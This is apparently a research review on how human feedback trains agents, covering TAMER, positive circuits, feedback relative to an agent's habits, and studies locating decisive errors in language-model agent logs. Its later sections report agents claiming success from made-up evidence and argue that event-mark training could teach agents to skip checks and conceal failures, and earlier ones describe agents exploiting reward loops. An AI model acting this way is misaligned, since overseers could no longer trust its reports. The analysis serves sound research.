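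In their Tetris game the agent made less than one move a second, so people could judge each move before the next. Their other task was harder to judge. Nineteen people trained a simulated car to rock back and forth until it could climb out of a valley, and the car chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds. TAMER therefore divided each signal among several recent steps. If f is the assumed probability density of the delay, then a step that began b seconds before the key press and ended a seconds before it receives

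credit = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from a to b

which is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that step. The credits for all steps add up to 1. For the car, Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to take any value between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds.

Suppose a household agent also acts in steps of 150 milliseconds. It walks up to the red cup, grasps it, lifts it, and turns towards the vase. The trainer approves of the grasp but takes about 0.8 seconds to press the key.

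| Time before the key press | Action | Credit if the assumed delay is 0.2–0.6 s | Credit if the assumed delay is 0.2–4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.60 s | Swinging towards the vase (four steps) | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 0.60–0.75 s | Lifting the cup | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.75–0.90 s | Closing its hand on the cup | 0 | 0.04 |
| Earlier | Walking up to the cup | 0 | 0.82 |

With the shorter assumed delay, the swing gets all the credit for the praise. If the agent swings round after every grasp, it will learn that the trainer likes it to swing a cup towards a vase. If the trainer had reacted in 0.4 seconds, the grasp would have received 0.375 of the credit.

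The longer delay comes from *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), which combined the method with a deep neural network so that people could train an agent to play an Atari bowling game from the screen image. With this delay, the grasp gets some credit, though still less than the swing. Over many attempts, the grasp can still get the higher score, because Deep TAMER fits each action's score to a weighted average of the signals that follow it. If the trainer praises every grasp, while swings are followed sometimes by praise and sometimes by criticism, the grasp will have the higher average. Averaging cannot, however, separate two actions that always occur together.

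Researchers have chosen very different delays. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* gives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds as typical but uses 0.2 for its own robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports success with just over one second, and explains that the right value depends on the trainer and the task. These settings worked, but they don't measure how long each person took to respond.

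An annotator with a recording can rewind and click on the grasp itself, so reaction time need not displace the mark, though annotators who browse quickly may not do so. Rewinding also doesn't shorten the delay between a cause and its visible result, such as a loose grip and the drop that follows.

### Feedback on actions that have not happened yet

TAMER's delay distribution assumes that the action comes before the feedback. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) found in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* that people don't always give feedback in that order. They asked 18 people to teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could move between a shelf, a table and an oven, and pick up, put down or use flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. Participants used the mouse to send positive or negative messages, which the instructions described as feedback, and could attach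 a message to an object by clicking on it.

Many participants used them as guidance instead. For 8 of the 18, fewer than half of the messages about an object concerned the one the robot had last used. Thomaz and colleagues also looked at positive messages about an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, sent while the robot faced it. There was no reason to praise an empty bowl or tray, so the only plausible meaning was a suggestion to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 participants sent such messages. In interviews, many said they had been pointing out what to use next.

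The learning algorithm ignored which object a message was about and treated every message as a reward for what the robot had just done. If someone praised the bowl just after the robot put down the spoon, the algorithm rewarded putting down the spoon. Many participants eventually noticed that messages about objects had no special effect and stopped sending them.

Guidance should be much rarer when people mark a recording, since the agent has already acted and nobody can steer it. Offline marking probably removes this habit more completely than any other that people show in live training.

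### More praise than criticism

On average, 69.8% of the feedback messages in Thomaz and colleagues' kitchen study were positive. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly, so its improvement cannot fully explain the imbalance. Several said they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Others may have stopped criticising it because it showed no immediate reaction.

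*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) found the same tendency in the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive the car. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more positive than negative reward.

People seem to encourage a robot even when they are watching a recording, which encouragement cannot change. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy to a target. Participants pressed one key for positive feedback and another for negative as they watched. Half of the recordings each person saw were clear failures. Even so, the ratio of positive to negative feedback averaged 1.71 when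 the robot had a plain face and 2.65 when it had a cuter one, with larger eyes set lower. Some participants spoke encouragingly to the robot or remarked that it was trying its best.

The difference between the faces may be due to chance (p = 0.061 in a one-sided test), and the ratios varied widely from person to person. A larger set of experiments gives little reason to expect a strong effect. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) recruited several hundred paid participants online to train an agent that looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. The agent's appearance made no statistically reliable difference to how people combined reward and punishment. A small effect of cuteness remains possible, because Loftin and colleagues counted broad strategies while Eggers and colleagues counted key presses.

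### How praise can keep an agent from finishing

Surplus praise can lead an agent that plans ahead to avoid its goal. If an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, the rewards stop too, so the agent may collect more reward by staying nearby.

Suppose a trainer gives 1 for every step towards the goal and −0.5 for every step away from it, and the agent is one step short. Finishing earns 1. Stepping back and forth for ever earns −0.5, 1, −0.5, 1 and so on, which with a discount factor γ comes to

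(γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.7 this is 0.39, so the agent finishes. With γ = 0.9 it is 2.1, and with γ = 0.99 it is 24.6, so the agent never finishes. The agent's behavior changes when the discount factor γ is about 0.82. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit.

They first looked for positive circuits in old data. They trained new agents, with different discount factors, on 19 fixed reward models based on feedback people had given the TAMER car. With no discounting (γ = 1), all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. Agents that never reached the top of the hill usually collected more predicted human reward than agents that did. This experiment is the closest of the live-training studies to how developers now use reward models, because people had finished giving feedback before the new agents began to exploit it.

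In the second experiment, people recruited online trained a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares. Each person's robot used one of five discount factors. Robots with higher discount factors, which give future rewards more weight, reached the water less often. After training, 35 of the 42 learned reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total reward. Even among people who had given mostly criticism, half had created such a loop.

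The live trainers did try to adapt. When the discount factor was 0.99 or 1, most of them gave more criticism than praise, the reverse of the usual pattern. One trainer, whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9, reported that the robot hardly responded to reward and that only punishment worked. The balance of praise and criticism therefore depends partly on how the agent behaves. Annotators of recordings can't adapt unless developers later show them how an agent trained on their marks behaves.

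Knox and Stone found a partial remedy in a new version of the maze task, where a robot that reached the water went back to the start and continued to collect rewards. Robots with discount factors from 0 to 0.99 then succeeded at similar rates. Valuing future rewards became an advantage when the researchers blocked the usual route. Nine of the 19 successfully trained robots with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way to the water, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values.

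The remedy worked less well with a learning method that is better suited to large tasks but mostly updates its estimates for squares near the robot. Because people gave mostly praise, visited squares gained value while unvisited ones stayed at zero, so the robot kept returning to squares it had already visited. The robot took a median of 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 using the method that updated every square equally.

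The recorded Playhouse episodes were more like the continuing maze task. They lasted five minutes whether or not the solver completed an instruction, so finishing did not cut off later rewards. This would have reduced the incentive to stay near a goal without reaching it, but not the incentive to repeat a loop that earned net positive reward, such as dropping a cup and picking it up again.

### Feedback relative to the agent's habits

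People who train reward models usually assume that the same behaviour deserves the same score whichever agent performs it. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The dog behaved in one of three ways: a "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a "good" dog took the shortest safe route. People rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, labelled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

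The researchers had programmed the dog in advance, so it ignored the feedback. In the first two episodes it followed its habit, and in the third it always took the roundabout route. The researchers compared the feedback on the first step of the third episode, which was identical for everyone. It averaged 9.8 from people who had been watching a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had been watching an alright dog, and −10.8 from those who had been watching a good dog. On average, people praised the step only when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior.

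MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its usual policy, and V(s) is the expected total reward if it follows that policy from s onward. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse the action is than following the usual policy.

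Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 1, the roundabout route 2 and the shortest safe route 3. The roundabout route has an advantage of about 1 when the dog nearly always crosses the green squares, but about −1 once the dog nearly always takes the shortest safe route. The advantage of the shortest safe route also shrinks as the dog adopts it, so praise for taking it fades. If the dog otherwise crosses the green squares, the shortest safe route has an advantage of 2 when the dog never takes it, 0.2 when it takes it nine times out of ten, and 0 when it always does.

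The experiment supports only part of this theory. An alright dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, yet people punished it. They punished it at least as harshly as a good dog that had got worse, although the theory predicts harsher punishment for the good dog (the difference was not statistically reliable). People may have been annoyed that the alright dog had ignored two episodes of feedback. It is safer to conclude that people judge a step against what they expect or want from this particular learner than that they calculate an advantage.

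MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for trainers whose standards change. In COACH, praise of any strength makes an action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence leaves the policy unchanged. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of the algorithm settles on a stable policy if feedback exactly equals the advantage. Real feedback probably only roughly meets this condition.

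An algorithm that assumes a trainer's standards are constant can abandon a correct behavior after it is rewarded, as a test on a small wheeled robot showed. A trainer used TAMER to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier bursts, so TAMER lowered its prediction for staying still below its prediction for driving forward.

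A reward model trained on event marks could make a similar mistake. The Playhouse raters marked recordings of imitation agents and of human players. If they praised a clumsy pick-up by an agent but criticised an equally clumsy one by a person, their marks would look like disagreement about pick-ups when they had actually applied two standards. With equal numbers of positive and negative marks, the best-fitting reward for a clumsy pick-up would be zero. Nobody has measured whether this happened. It would be less likely if raters saw the recordings in random order, without knowing who controlled the avatar, because they would have had little chance to form expectations about any one player.

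People can change the kind of feedback they give, as well as whether it is positive or negative. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played a teaching game in which one guided the other by text message. Teachers at first described what was good or bad in the game to correct specific behaviour, then moved towards simple evaluation as the learner's score improved. Event marks allow only evaluation, which these teachers relied on less when their learners were weakest.

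### How often people respond

Live trainers respond far more often than the Playhouse raters, who averaged one mark every 21 seconds. Warnell and colleagues observed about one signal per 25 steps. Their bowling game ran at about 20 steps a second, so this was about one signal every 1.25 seconds, or on the order of 1,000 in a 15-minute session.

Only one step in 25 had its own signal, but few steps went without credit. With an assumed delay of 0.2 to 4 seconds, each signal applied to about 76 earlier steps, so a typical step received a share of about three signals. This was enough for the bowling game, where after 15 minutes all nine trainers had agents that scored at least as well as they did. If each Playhouse mark were spread over the same 3.8 seconds, the marks would cover less than a fifth of a recording, even if no two windows overlapped.

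The rate also changes during training. Most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could improve the agent any further. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), another study of TAMER, people responded more often at first and then much less. Thomaz and colleagues had also expected a decline, but the number of messages their participants gave per action rose over the first three quarters of training. By then many were sending about one message per action. In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping.

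These results are compatible if people give more feedback while they are learning that it works and less once the agent is good enough. But tiredness would produce a similar decline, and the feedback counts alone can't separate the two explanations. The difference matters for a reward model because late silence is a sign of approval if people stop when the agent is doing well, but carries no information about the agent if they stop because they are tired.

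In 2009, TAMER learned nothing from steps without feedback because, as Knox and Stone explained, the trainer might not be paying attention or might have been satisfied and left. In their later maze experiments, they updated the model at every step, so a step without feedback counted as worth zero, much like an unmarked stretch in the Playhouse loss.

### What teachers mean by silence

Some teachers use silence deliberately. A dog trainer who gives treats for correct behaviour and never punishes relies on the dog to notice when no treat comes. Loftin and colleagues found in their first study that this strategy was common among people training a virtual dog to chase away rats. Their longer report shows how much this finding depends on whom researchers recruit.

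The 227 cases in the original count were training sessions by 105 volunteers, some of them recruited through online dog-training communities. In the first of the two volunteer studies, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to rely on reward alone. Paid online participants, by contrast, responded to both correct and wrong actions in 86% of 519 sessions and relied mainly on reward in only 11%, although this count excludes sessions in which the agent learned less than half of the task.

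| Usual response | Volunteers (227 sessions) | Paid participants (519 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to correct and wrong actions | 93 | 446 |
| Reward correct actions, ignore wrong ones | 125 | 59 |
| Punish wrong actions, ignore correct ones | 6 | 4 |
| Rarely respond | 3 | 10 |

In most of the volunteers' sessions, silence after an action was a sign that the action was wrong. The paid participants were rarely silent, and their silence was much less informative. A developer who learned to interpret silence from one group would misread it in the other.

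The same person can also change strategy during a session. In the first volunteer study, people used the same strategy in both halves of 85% of sessions. The most common change, in 7% of sessions, was from relying on reward to responding to both correct and wrong actions. Loftin and colleagues suggest that once the dog was mostly right, people began to single out its remaining errors. Silence after a wrong action would then be common early in such a session and rare later.

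Developers can tell trainers in advance how the agent will interpret silence. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) reports that Cederborg and colleagues told some trainers that the agent would take their silence as positive, and others that it would take it as negative. The agent learned well only when it interpreted silence as its trainers had been told it would. Written guidelines for annotators who mark the moments they notice could also define silence, for example by stating that an unmarked minute counts as acceptable.

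### Rewards as messages

The rewards people give can form positive circuits, which are loops that a reward-maximising agent can repeat to keep gaining reward. People may overlook these loops, or they may never have meant their rewards as something for the agent to collect.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a dog, Fido, whose owner wants it to follow a path to the house without trampling the flowers. The owner gives Fido a biscuit for each step along the path. If Fido takes each biscuit to mean that the step was correct, it will learn the whole route. If it only wants biscuits, it should walk some way along the path, go back, and walk the same stretch again. An owner who thinks of biscuits as an incentive should foresee this, or at least stop rewarding the middle of the path once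 Fido starts going back and forth.

Ho and colleagues tested which view people take in three sets of experiments. In the first, people gave feedback on separate actions by virtual dogs. In the second, they taught a virtual dog programmed to improve over time. In the third, they taught working algorithms, some of which tried to maximise reward while others treated it as information about which actions were correct. Across the experiments, people were strongly biased towards using rewards and punishments as messages.

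People seem to understand punishment as communication. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one. If people saw punishment only as an incentive, they would expect the harmless one to have no effect.

This suggests that an event mark means something like "that was right" or "that was wrong", not how much the event is worth. A trainer who praises ten steps along a path and then praises the arrival isn't claiming that the ten steps together are worth ten times as much as arriving. But once a reward model turns the marks into scores, the agent adds them up, and it can collect more reward by repeating praised steps in a loop.

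TAMER treats marks purely as comments on single actions by ignoring future rewards. This makes positive circuits harmless, but the trainer has to foresee the consequences of every action that matters and judge it accordingly. Knox and Stone describe this as micromanaging the agent. A trainer who doesn't realise that a loose grip leads to a drop will never correct the grip, and a TAMER agent won't trace the drop back to the grip.

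The evidence that people use feedback as messages comes mainly from small, well-defined tasks in which each step is right or wrong. People may think more about incentives, as some of the maze trainers did when they switched to punishment, but only if they see the agent exploiting their rewards.

### Judging an agent that cannot respond

An earlier study, summarised by Loftin and colleagues, found little difference in feedback between people who thought they were teaching an agent and people who thought they were criticising a fixed performance, which their feedback could not change. Eggers and colleagues also found a surplus of praise for a recorded robot. It is therefore reasonable to expect habits of judgement to carry over from live teaching to annotation, although neither study let people rewind or lasted as long as a day of annotation work.

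Rewinding should at least reduce accidental errors. Loftin and colleagues estimated that 8.5% of the volunteers' explicit feedback had the wrong sign, compared with 3.4% for a group of paid participants. Some people said they had pressed the wrong button or mistimed their response. An annotator can remove a mistaken click and try again, but rewatching will not correct a mark that follows from a mistaken belief about what the agent should have done.

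## Annotated agent logs: how far the visible failure lies from its cause

Rewinding a recording lets an annotator put the negative mark on the loose grip instead of the drop, but only if they have worked out that the grip was the cause. The cause is harder to find in the logs of language-model agents, which carry out tasks by writing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next, often for a hundred steps or more. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have searched failed episodes for the step that caused the failure. They weren't collecting feedback for training, but their data show how far that step is from the event an observer would notice.

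### The search for the decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, an early collection of 184 logs of failed episodes from 127 teams of cooperating agents. The paper defines an error as decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and having the agents act correctly from then on, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts.

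The annotators had to imagine this correction, because they couldn't rerun the agents. The definition is also generous, since a perfect continuation could rescue many episodes, while real agents go on making mistakes. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the logs, or about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Anthropic's model Claude reread 88 of these logs and look for the step where the error first entered. Claude chose the same step as the experts in 40 logs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. Where it chose an earlier step, a plan or a list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption that the experts' step acted on. The paper has no figures on whether people following the same instructions would agree with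 Claude.

The paper also reports, from a simple text search of Who&When, that the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of the 58 episodes from one hand-built team. In 25 of these, the program running the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The experts had blamed some other agent in 21 of those 25. They may have been right in some cases, because an agent could have gone wrong before the crash, but the labels don't show that a crash occurred.

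### Error, lock-in and first sign

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) marks three points in each failed episode, because a single label for "where it went wrong" doesn't show when the failure became locked in or visible. The decisive error is the one that, in hindsight, determined the failure. Lock-in is the point after which the agent never recovered, though another attempt might have. The first observable sign is the first step where the log shows a problem, such as an error message or a failed test.

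| Episode | Decisive error | Lock-in | First observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked case | Step 4 | Step 7 | Step 14 |
| Website in the wrong folder | Step 2 | Step 6 | Step 23 |
| Median of 1,184 failed episodes | Step 7 | About step 12 | About step 16 |

In the worked case, the agent goes wrong at step 4 and can still recover until step 7, when the error is locked in. The error first appears in the log at step 14, when the agent runs a check. Zhao and colleagues call the three steps from error to lock-in the fix window, and the seven steps from lock-in to first sign the observability lag.

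The second row describes a real episode. An agent had to build a website inside a repository, a project folder whose changes the program Git records. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page in the wrong folder. The first visible sign of the mistake came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work and Git returned an error because it was not in a repository. The twenty steps in between would have looked competent to anyone reading along.

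Decisive errors generally came early in failed episodes, which had a median length of 27 steps. The median first sign came about nine steps after the median error, but the typical gap within one episode may differ. For example, the medians for error and lock-in are five steps apart, yet the median fix window was a single step. The first-sign median also excludes episodes that had no sign.

Claude drafted the labels in this study, and two people then independently reviewed every failed episode and settled the final labels. Their agreement was high (kappa of 0.78 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though starting from the same draft may have raised it. The agents ran on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now outdated, so the exact step numbers matter less than the order of events.

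What counts as observable also depends on how closely someone reads the log. Wang and colleagues found that 68 of the 95 failed episodes in their full sample contained evidence against the error before the failing answer or the end of the episode. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those 68 episodes, and in 41 they never mentioned it. An annotator who skims an agent's account of its progress would presumably miss the evidence too.

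Zhao and colleagues also tested how well lock-in can be detected without hindsight, by giving another model only the opening part of an episode and asking whether it had already passed lock-in. The model's "yes" answers were right 82% of the time, but it identified only 18% of the locked-in cases when given just the task's name, and 29% when also given the task's main requirements. Its median warning came no earlier than lock-in. An annotator who marks events during a first viewing is in a similar position, although a person might detect more than this model did.

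### Many errors in one episode

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 longer failures, with a median length of 145 steps, from tasks such as software repair, web browsing and travel planning. The decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28.4% of the episodes more than 100 steps followed it. These distances aren't comparable with Zhao and colleagues' gaps because they run to the end of the episode rather than to the first observable sign. They show how far back someone would have to search knowing only that the episode had ended badly.

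In one of these episodes, a team of agents planned a three-day trip on a $1,200 budget. At step 73, the lodging agent began recording nightly prices as totals for two nights, including $317 for the apartment the team eventually chose. A checking agent approved the budget and later rechecked the lodging without noticing the error. The managing agent then corrected a separate mistake in the food budget but not the lodging price. Flights and two nights' lodging alone cost $1,230, which was over budget. Someone marking events could easily have rewarded the visible correction and overlooked the price entries, which look like routine notes.

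Twenty-two computer science students annotated these logs, typically spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. In 310 comparisons between two students who had read the same log, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, differed by one to five steps 10% of the time, and differed by more than 20 steps 38.1% of the time. Most disagreements were therefore about which error had caused the failure, not where a particular error began. Two experts later resolved the disagreements, and the researchers dropped 60 of 1,200 episodes, including those whose cause remained unclear, so the final labels look more certain than the students' first readings were.

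A failed episode can contain many errors. In a pilot study in *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators examined all 1,373 steps of 50 failed episodes, and a step counted as an error only if all three marked it independently. They found 381 errors, or 7.6 per episode. Existing labels identified one decisive error in each episode, which left 331 others. The agents later repaired 205 of these, 104 persisted to the end, and 22 did no harm because nothing depended on them, as when an agent counted four search results as two. Agreement was only moderate on whether a step was an error (a kappa of 0.538) and lower on what became of the error (0.378).

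If a rater found all 381 errors and gave each a negative mark, only 50 of the marks, or 13%, would fall on a decisive error. If raters marked miscounted search results as often as the mistake that ruined the task, the Playhouse loss would penalize the two equally. Marks on the other errors would still have some value, because even a repaired error wastes time.

Qi and colleagues also labelled 486 failures in customer service and software repair, and many of the decisive errors came in the middle or late part of the episode. Agents in these tasks first gather information, by questioning a customer or exploring the code, and make their important decisions afterwards. The annotators saw suggestions from three language models before choosing the decisive step, which may have influenced them, although no model's suggestions consistently matched the final labels.

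### Rerunning the agent from successive steps

The labels described so far all come from reading a log. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, found a way to measure where an agent lost the task. They reconstruct the state of the computer after a chosen step of a failed episode, give the agent its own record up to that point, and let it continue many times. The share of these continuations that succeed is an estimate of

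V(h_t) = P(success, given the history h_t and the steps remaining)

where h_t is everything that happened up to step t. The loss at step t is

Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

In a failed episode, the chance of success starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero, so the losses over all the steps add up to that rate. The decisive step is the one with the largest loss. The researchers also identify a point of no return, the step from which they are statistically confident that the chance of success stays below 15%.

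This definition assumes that the agent continues with its usual skill, whereas Who&When assumes that it continues perfectly. The loss is closely related to the advantage function, which MacGlashan and colleagues proposed as a model of human feedback. When the environment responds predictably, the loss is the negative of the chosen action's advantage. If negative marks followed the advantage, they would fall on the steps where V drops.

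Estimating V takes hundreds of continuations per episode, so the researchers started with widely spaced steps and then narrowed in on the largest drops in V. Their main agent used an open-weight Qwen model with 27 billion parameters to repair software. It attempted 150 tasks eight times each, and the researchers kept the 21 it solved between two and six times. The agent nearly always failed or nearly always succeeded on the other tasks, so they would have learned little from a failed episode. They analysed 47 failures, with an average of 331 continuations each.

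In one log, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in a plotting library. After step 5, when it had read the relevant code, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. At step 6 it decided that the fault must lie elsewhere and searched for another file. The search was harmless in itself, but none of the 32 continuations from that point succeeded. Three of the four language models that judged the log put the first mistake at step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth chose step 49, a test run that passed.

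The four judges, all OpenAI models, rarely found the decisive step in the other episodes either. One human annotator with a software engineering background labelled 30 of the same failures under the same instructions.

| Where the label fell | Four AI judges (188 answers) | Human annotator (30 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decisive step | 67 | 3 |
| At the decisive step, or in the narrow range containing it | 7 | 2 |
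| After it, but no later than the point of no return | 45 | 8 |
| After the point of no return | 43 | 10 |
| "No mistake" | 26 | 7 |

At 66% of the steps the judges chose, the chance of success did not fall. The same was true of 5 of the 10 human labels that the researchers could test this way. Results were similar for a smaller Qwen agent, where the judges chose the decisive step in 14 of 240 answers.

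In the 40 episodes with an explicit failure signal, such as a failed test, only 3 of the judges' 138 labels and none of the human's 19 were within one step of the first signal. The judges usually chose a step where the agent stated or acted on a wrong idea. They may have avoided error messages because they were told that the computer's response is never itself a mistake.

The judges favoured actions that look consequential. Code edits received 31% of their labels but made up 6% of the decisive steps. Reads, such as opening or searching a file, made up 81% of the decisive steps, but they also made up 75% of all steps.

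Shen and colleagues list the decisive step and the first failure signal for each of the 40 episodes, which lets readers calculate the gap between them. The signal came after the decisive step in 32 episodes and before it in the other 8, and the median gap across all 40 was 23 steps. In 24 episodes, the signal came after the point of no return. These gaps are somewhat inflated because the researchers ignored any error message that appeared before the agent's first edit. Some of the later messages may also have been unrelated to the cause of the failure.

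The measured decisive step is uncertain too. When the researchers simulated their own procedure, it found the exact step 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. In 30 of the 47 failures, no single step accounted for half of the drop in the agent's chances of success. The chances fell gradually, so looking for one cause made little sense. The point of no return is more reliable, and a large share of the labels came after it.

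### Looking for causes and marking events

The annotators in these studies were asked to find causes, not to mark whatever moments seemed good or bad. They had written definitions and often half an hour for each log, whereas the Playhouse raters browsed quickly for conspicuous progress and mistakes. Even people searching for the cause often disagree about it, so people who mark events as they notice them will probably find it less often. They would presumably also mark more error messages and failed tests, but no study of agent logs has tested this.

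A further difference is that most of the annotators knew every episode had failed, which encourages a thorough search but also risks outcome bias. Shen and colleagues mixed ten successful episodes in with 30 failures. Their four AI judges found mistakes in eight, eight, four and three of the ten successes. The human annotator, who didn't know the outcomes, found a mistake in only one success, but also saw nothing wrong in 7 of the failures. Someone marking events without knowing the outcome might likewise raise few false alarms and leave some failures with no negative mark.

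Language models also helped produce most of the human labels. They wrote the drafts in Zhao and colleagues' study, the suggestions in Qi and colleagues' benchmark, and the summaries that the LongRCA students used to navigate the logs. A model's draft could draw people's attention to the same steps and make them appear to agree more than they otherwise would. The logs are also text, in which an agent often writes down its reasons. A video of a household robot shows a loose grip without any such explanation, though physical causes may be easier to see than a mistaken belief about software.

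### What a mark on the visible failure would teach

Suppose a rater watching the website episode marks step 23, where Git reports the error, as negative. Under the Playhouse loss, utility stays level from step 2 to step 22 and falls at step 23. If raters mark such messages 90% of the time and C = 1, the penalty is 1.11. It applies to an ordinary attempt to save the work, which gave the agent its first sign in more than twenty steps that something was wrong. The failed command at step 2 gets no penalty of its own.

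During reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0.96 per step, 42% of the penalty still reaches that command, 21 steps earlier. Over many episodes, the agent could learn that entering the folder carelessly tends to end badly. But it can also avoid the penalty by not running the command that exposes the error, which is easier to learn.

A simple calculation shows when an agent would stop checking its work. Let q be the probability that the work contains a fault, a the reward for a check that passes, and b the penalty for a check that reveals a fault. Running the check is worth

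(1 − q)a − qb

Suppose raters mark half of the passed checks as positive and 90% of the failed ones as negative. With C = 1, a is 0.22 and b is 1.11, so the check is worth running only if q is below about 0.17. The agent would run the check when the work is probably sound and skip it when the work is likely to be faulty.

The incentive to skip checks weakens if a failed check leads to a repair that raters reward. If half of the failed checks led to a repair worth 1.11, the agent would keep checking until q reached about 0.28. The incentive would also weaken if raters penalised the undiscovered fault at the end of the episode, since skipping the check would then only postpone the penalty. But the first sign of a fault often appears too late for a repair, as in the 24 episodes where it came after the point of no return. Raters who see no error message may also fail to notice the fault.

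Zhao and colleagues' data suggest that this would discourage a useful habit. Before lock-in, agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful episodes but only 37% of failed ones, although signals were about equally common in both. This is a correlation, and easier tasks may produce clearer signals. Discouraging some checks would also do little harm. In 28% of the failed episodes, the agent spent most of its remaining steps after lock-in on checks that could no longer change the result.

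In 26% of the failed episodes, the agent claimed success based on made-up evidence, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in. A rater who believed such a claim would mark it as positive, but would give a negative mark to an agent that ran a real test and reported the failure. Based on how the loss works, training on these marks would teach an agent to conceal its failures, but nobody has tested this prediction.

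Guidelines for raters could remove part of the problem even when nobody can find the cause. Zhang and colleagues' rules for LongRCA Bench exclude any step that merely exposes an existing error. Raters of ordinary episodes who followed this rule would leave the Git message at step 23 unmarked, and utility would stay level there. The careless command at step 2 would still go unpenalized, but the agent would no longer lose reward for discovering the error.

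## Tests of what annotators' judgements depend on

The calculations for the Playhouse loss began with assumed marking probabilities and didn't cover how people reach a judgement. Researchers can test ideas about this by writing each one as a formula, fitting the formulas to the same human judgements, and checking which best predicts judgements left out of the fitting. Most of these tests use comparisons between short clips, but one uses the moments when people stepped in to correct a robot, which is closer to event marking.

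### The equal-weight assumption

Most reward models trained on comparisons assume that people judge a clip by adding up its rewards. If the steps of a clip have the rewards r1, r2, …, rn, its score is

r1 + r2 + … + rn

and the Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two such scores into the probability that a person prefers one clip. Every step has the same weight, and the order of the steps makes no difference.

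In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) admit that the assumption that annotators weigh every step equally is attractive for its mathematical convenience rather than its psychological support. They cite the peak-end rule as a reason to expect people watching a video to give extra weight to late or intense moments. In their experiments, they played the two clips side by side in an endless loop, hoping to reduce this effect, but did not test whether it worked. Their reward model still added up the steps' rewards with equal weight.

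Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, also mention the peak-end rule, and they did change the model. Their non-Markovian reward model lets the reward for a step depend on earlier events as well as the current situation and action. In one of their tasks, reaching a treasure earns a reward only if the agent has collected a key, but the model sees only the agent's position. A network without memory predicted the scores of whole episodes with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for one with memory. However, a program supplied all the scores, and none of the five tasks included a peak-end bias. Neither paper therefore tested whether the rule describes annotators.

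### Where a clip starts and ends

Suppose a household agent is five steps from putting a cup on the table and loses 1 point per step until it does. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the table, and another shows it taking two steps away. Each clip totals −2, so the equal-weight model predicts no preference, although almost anyone would choose the first.

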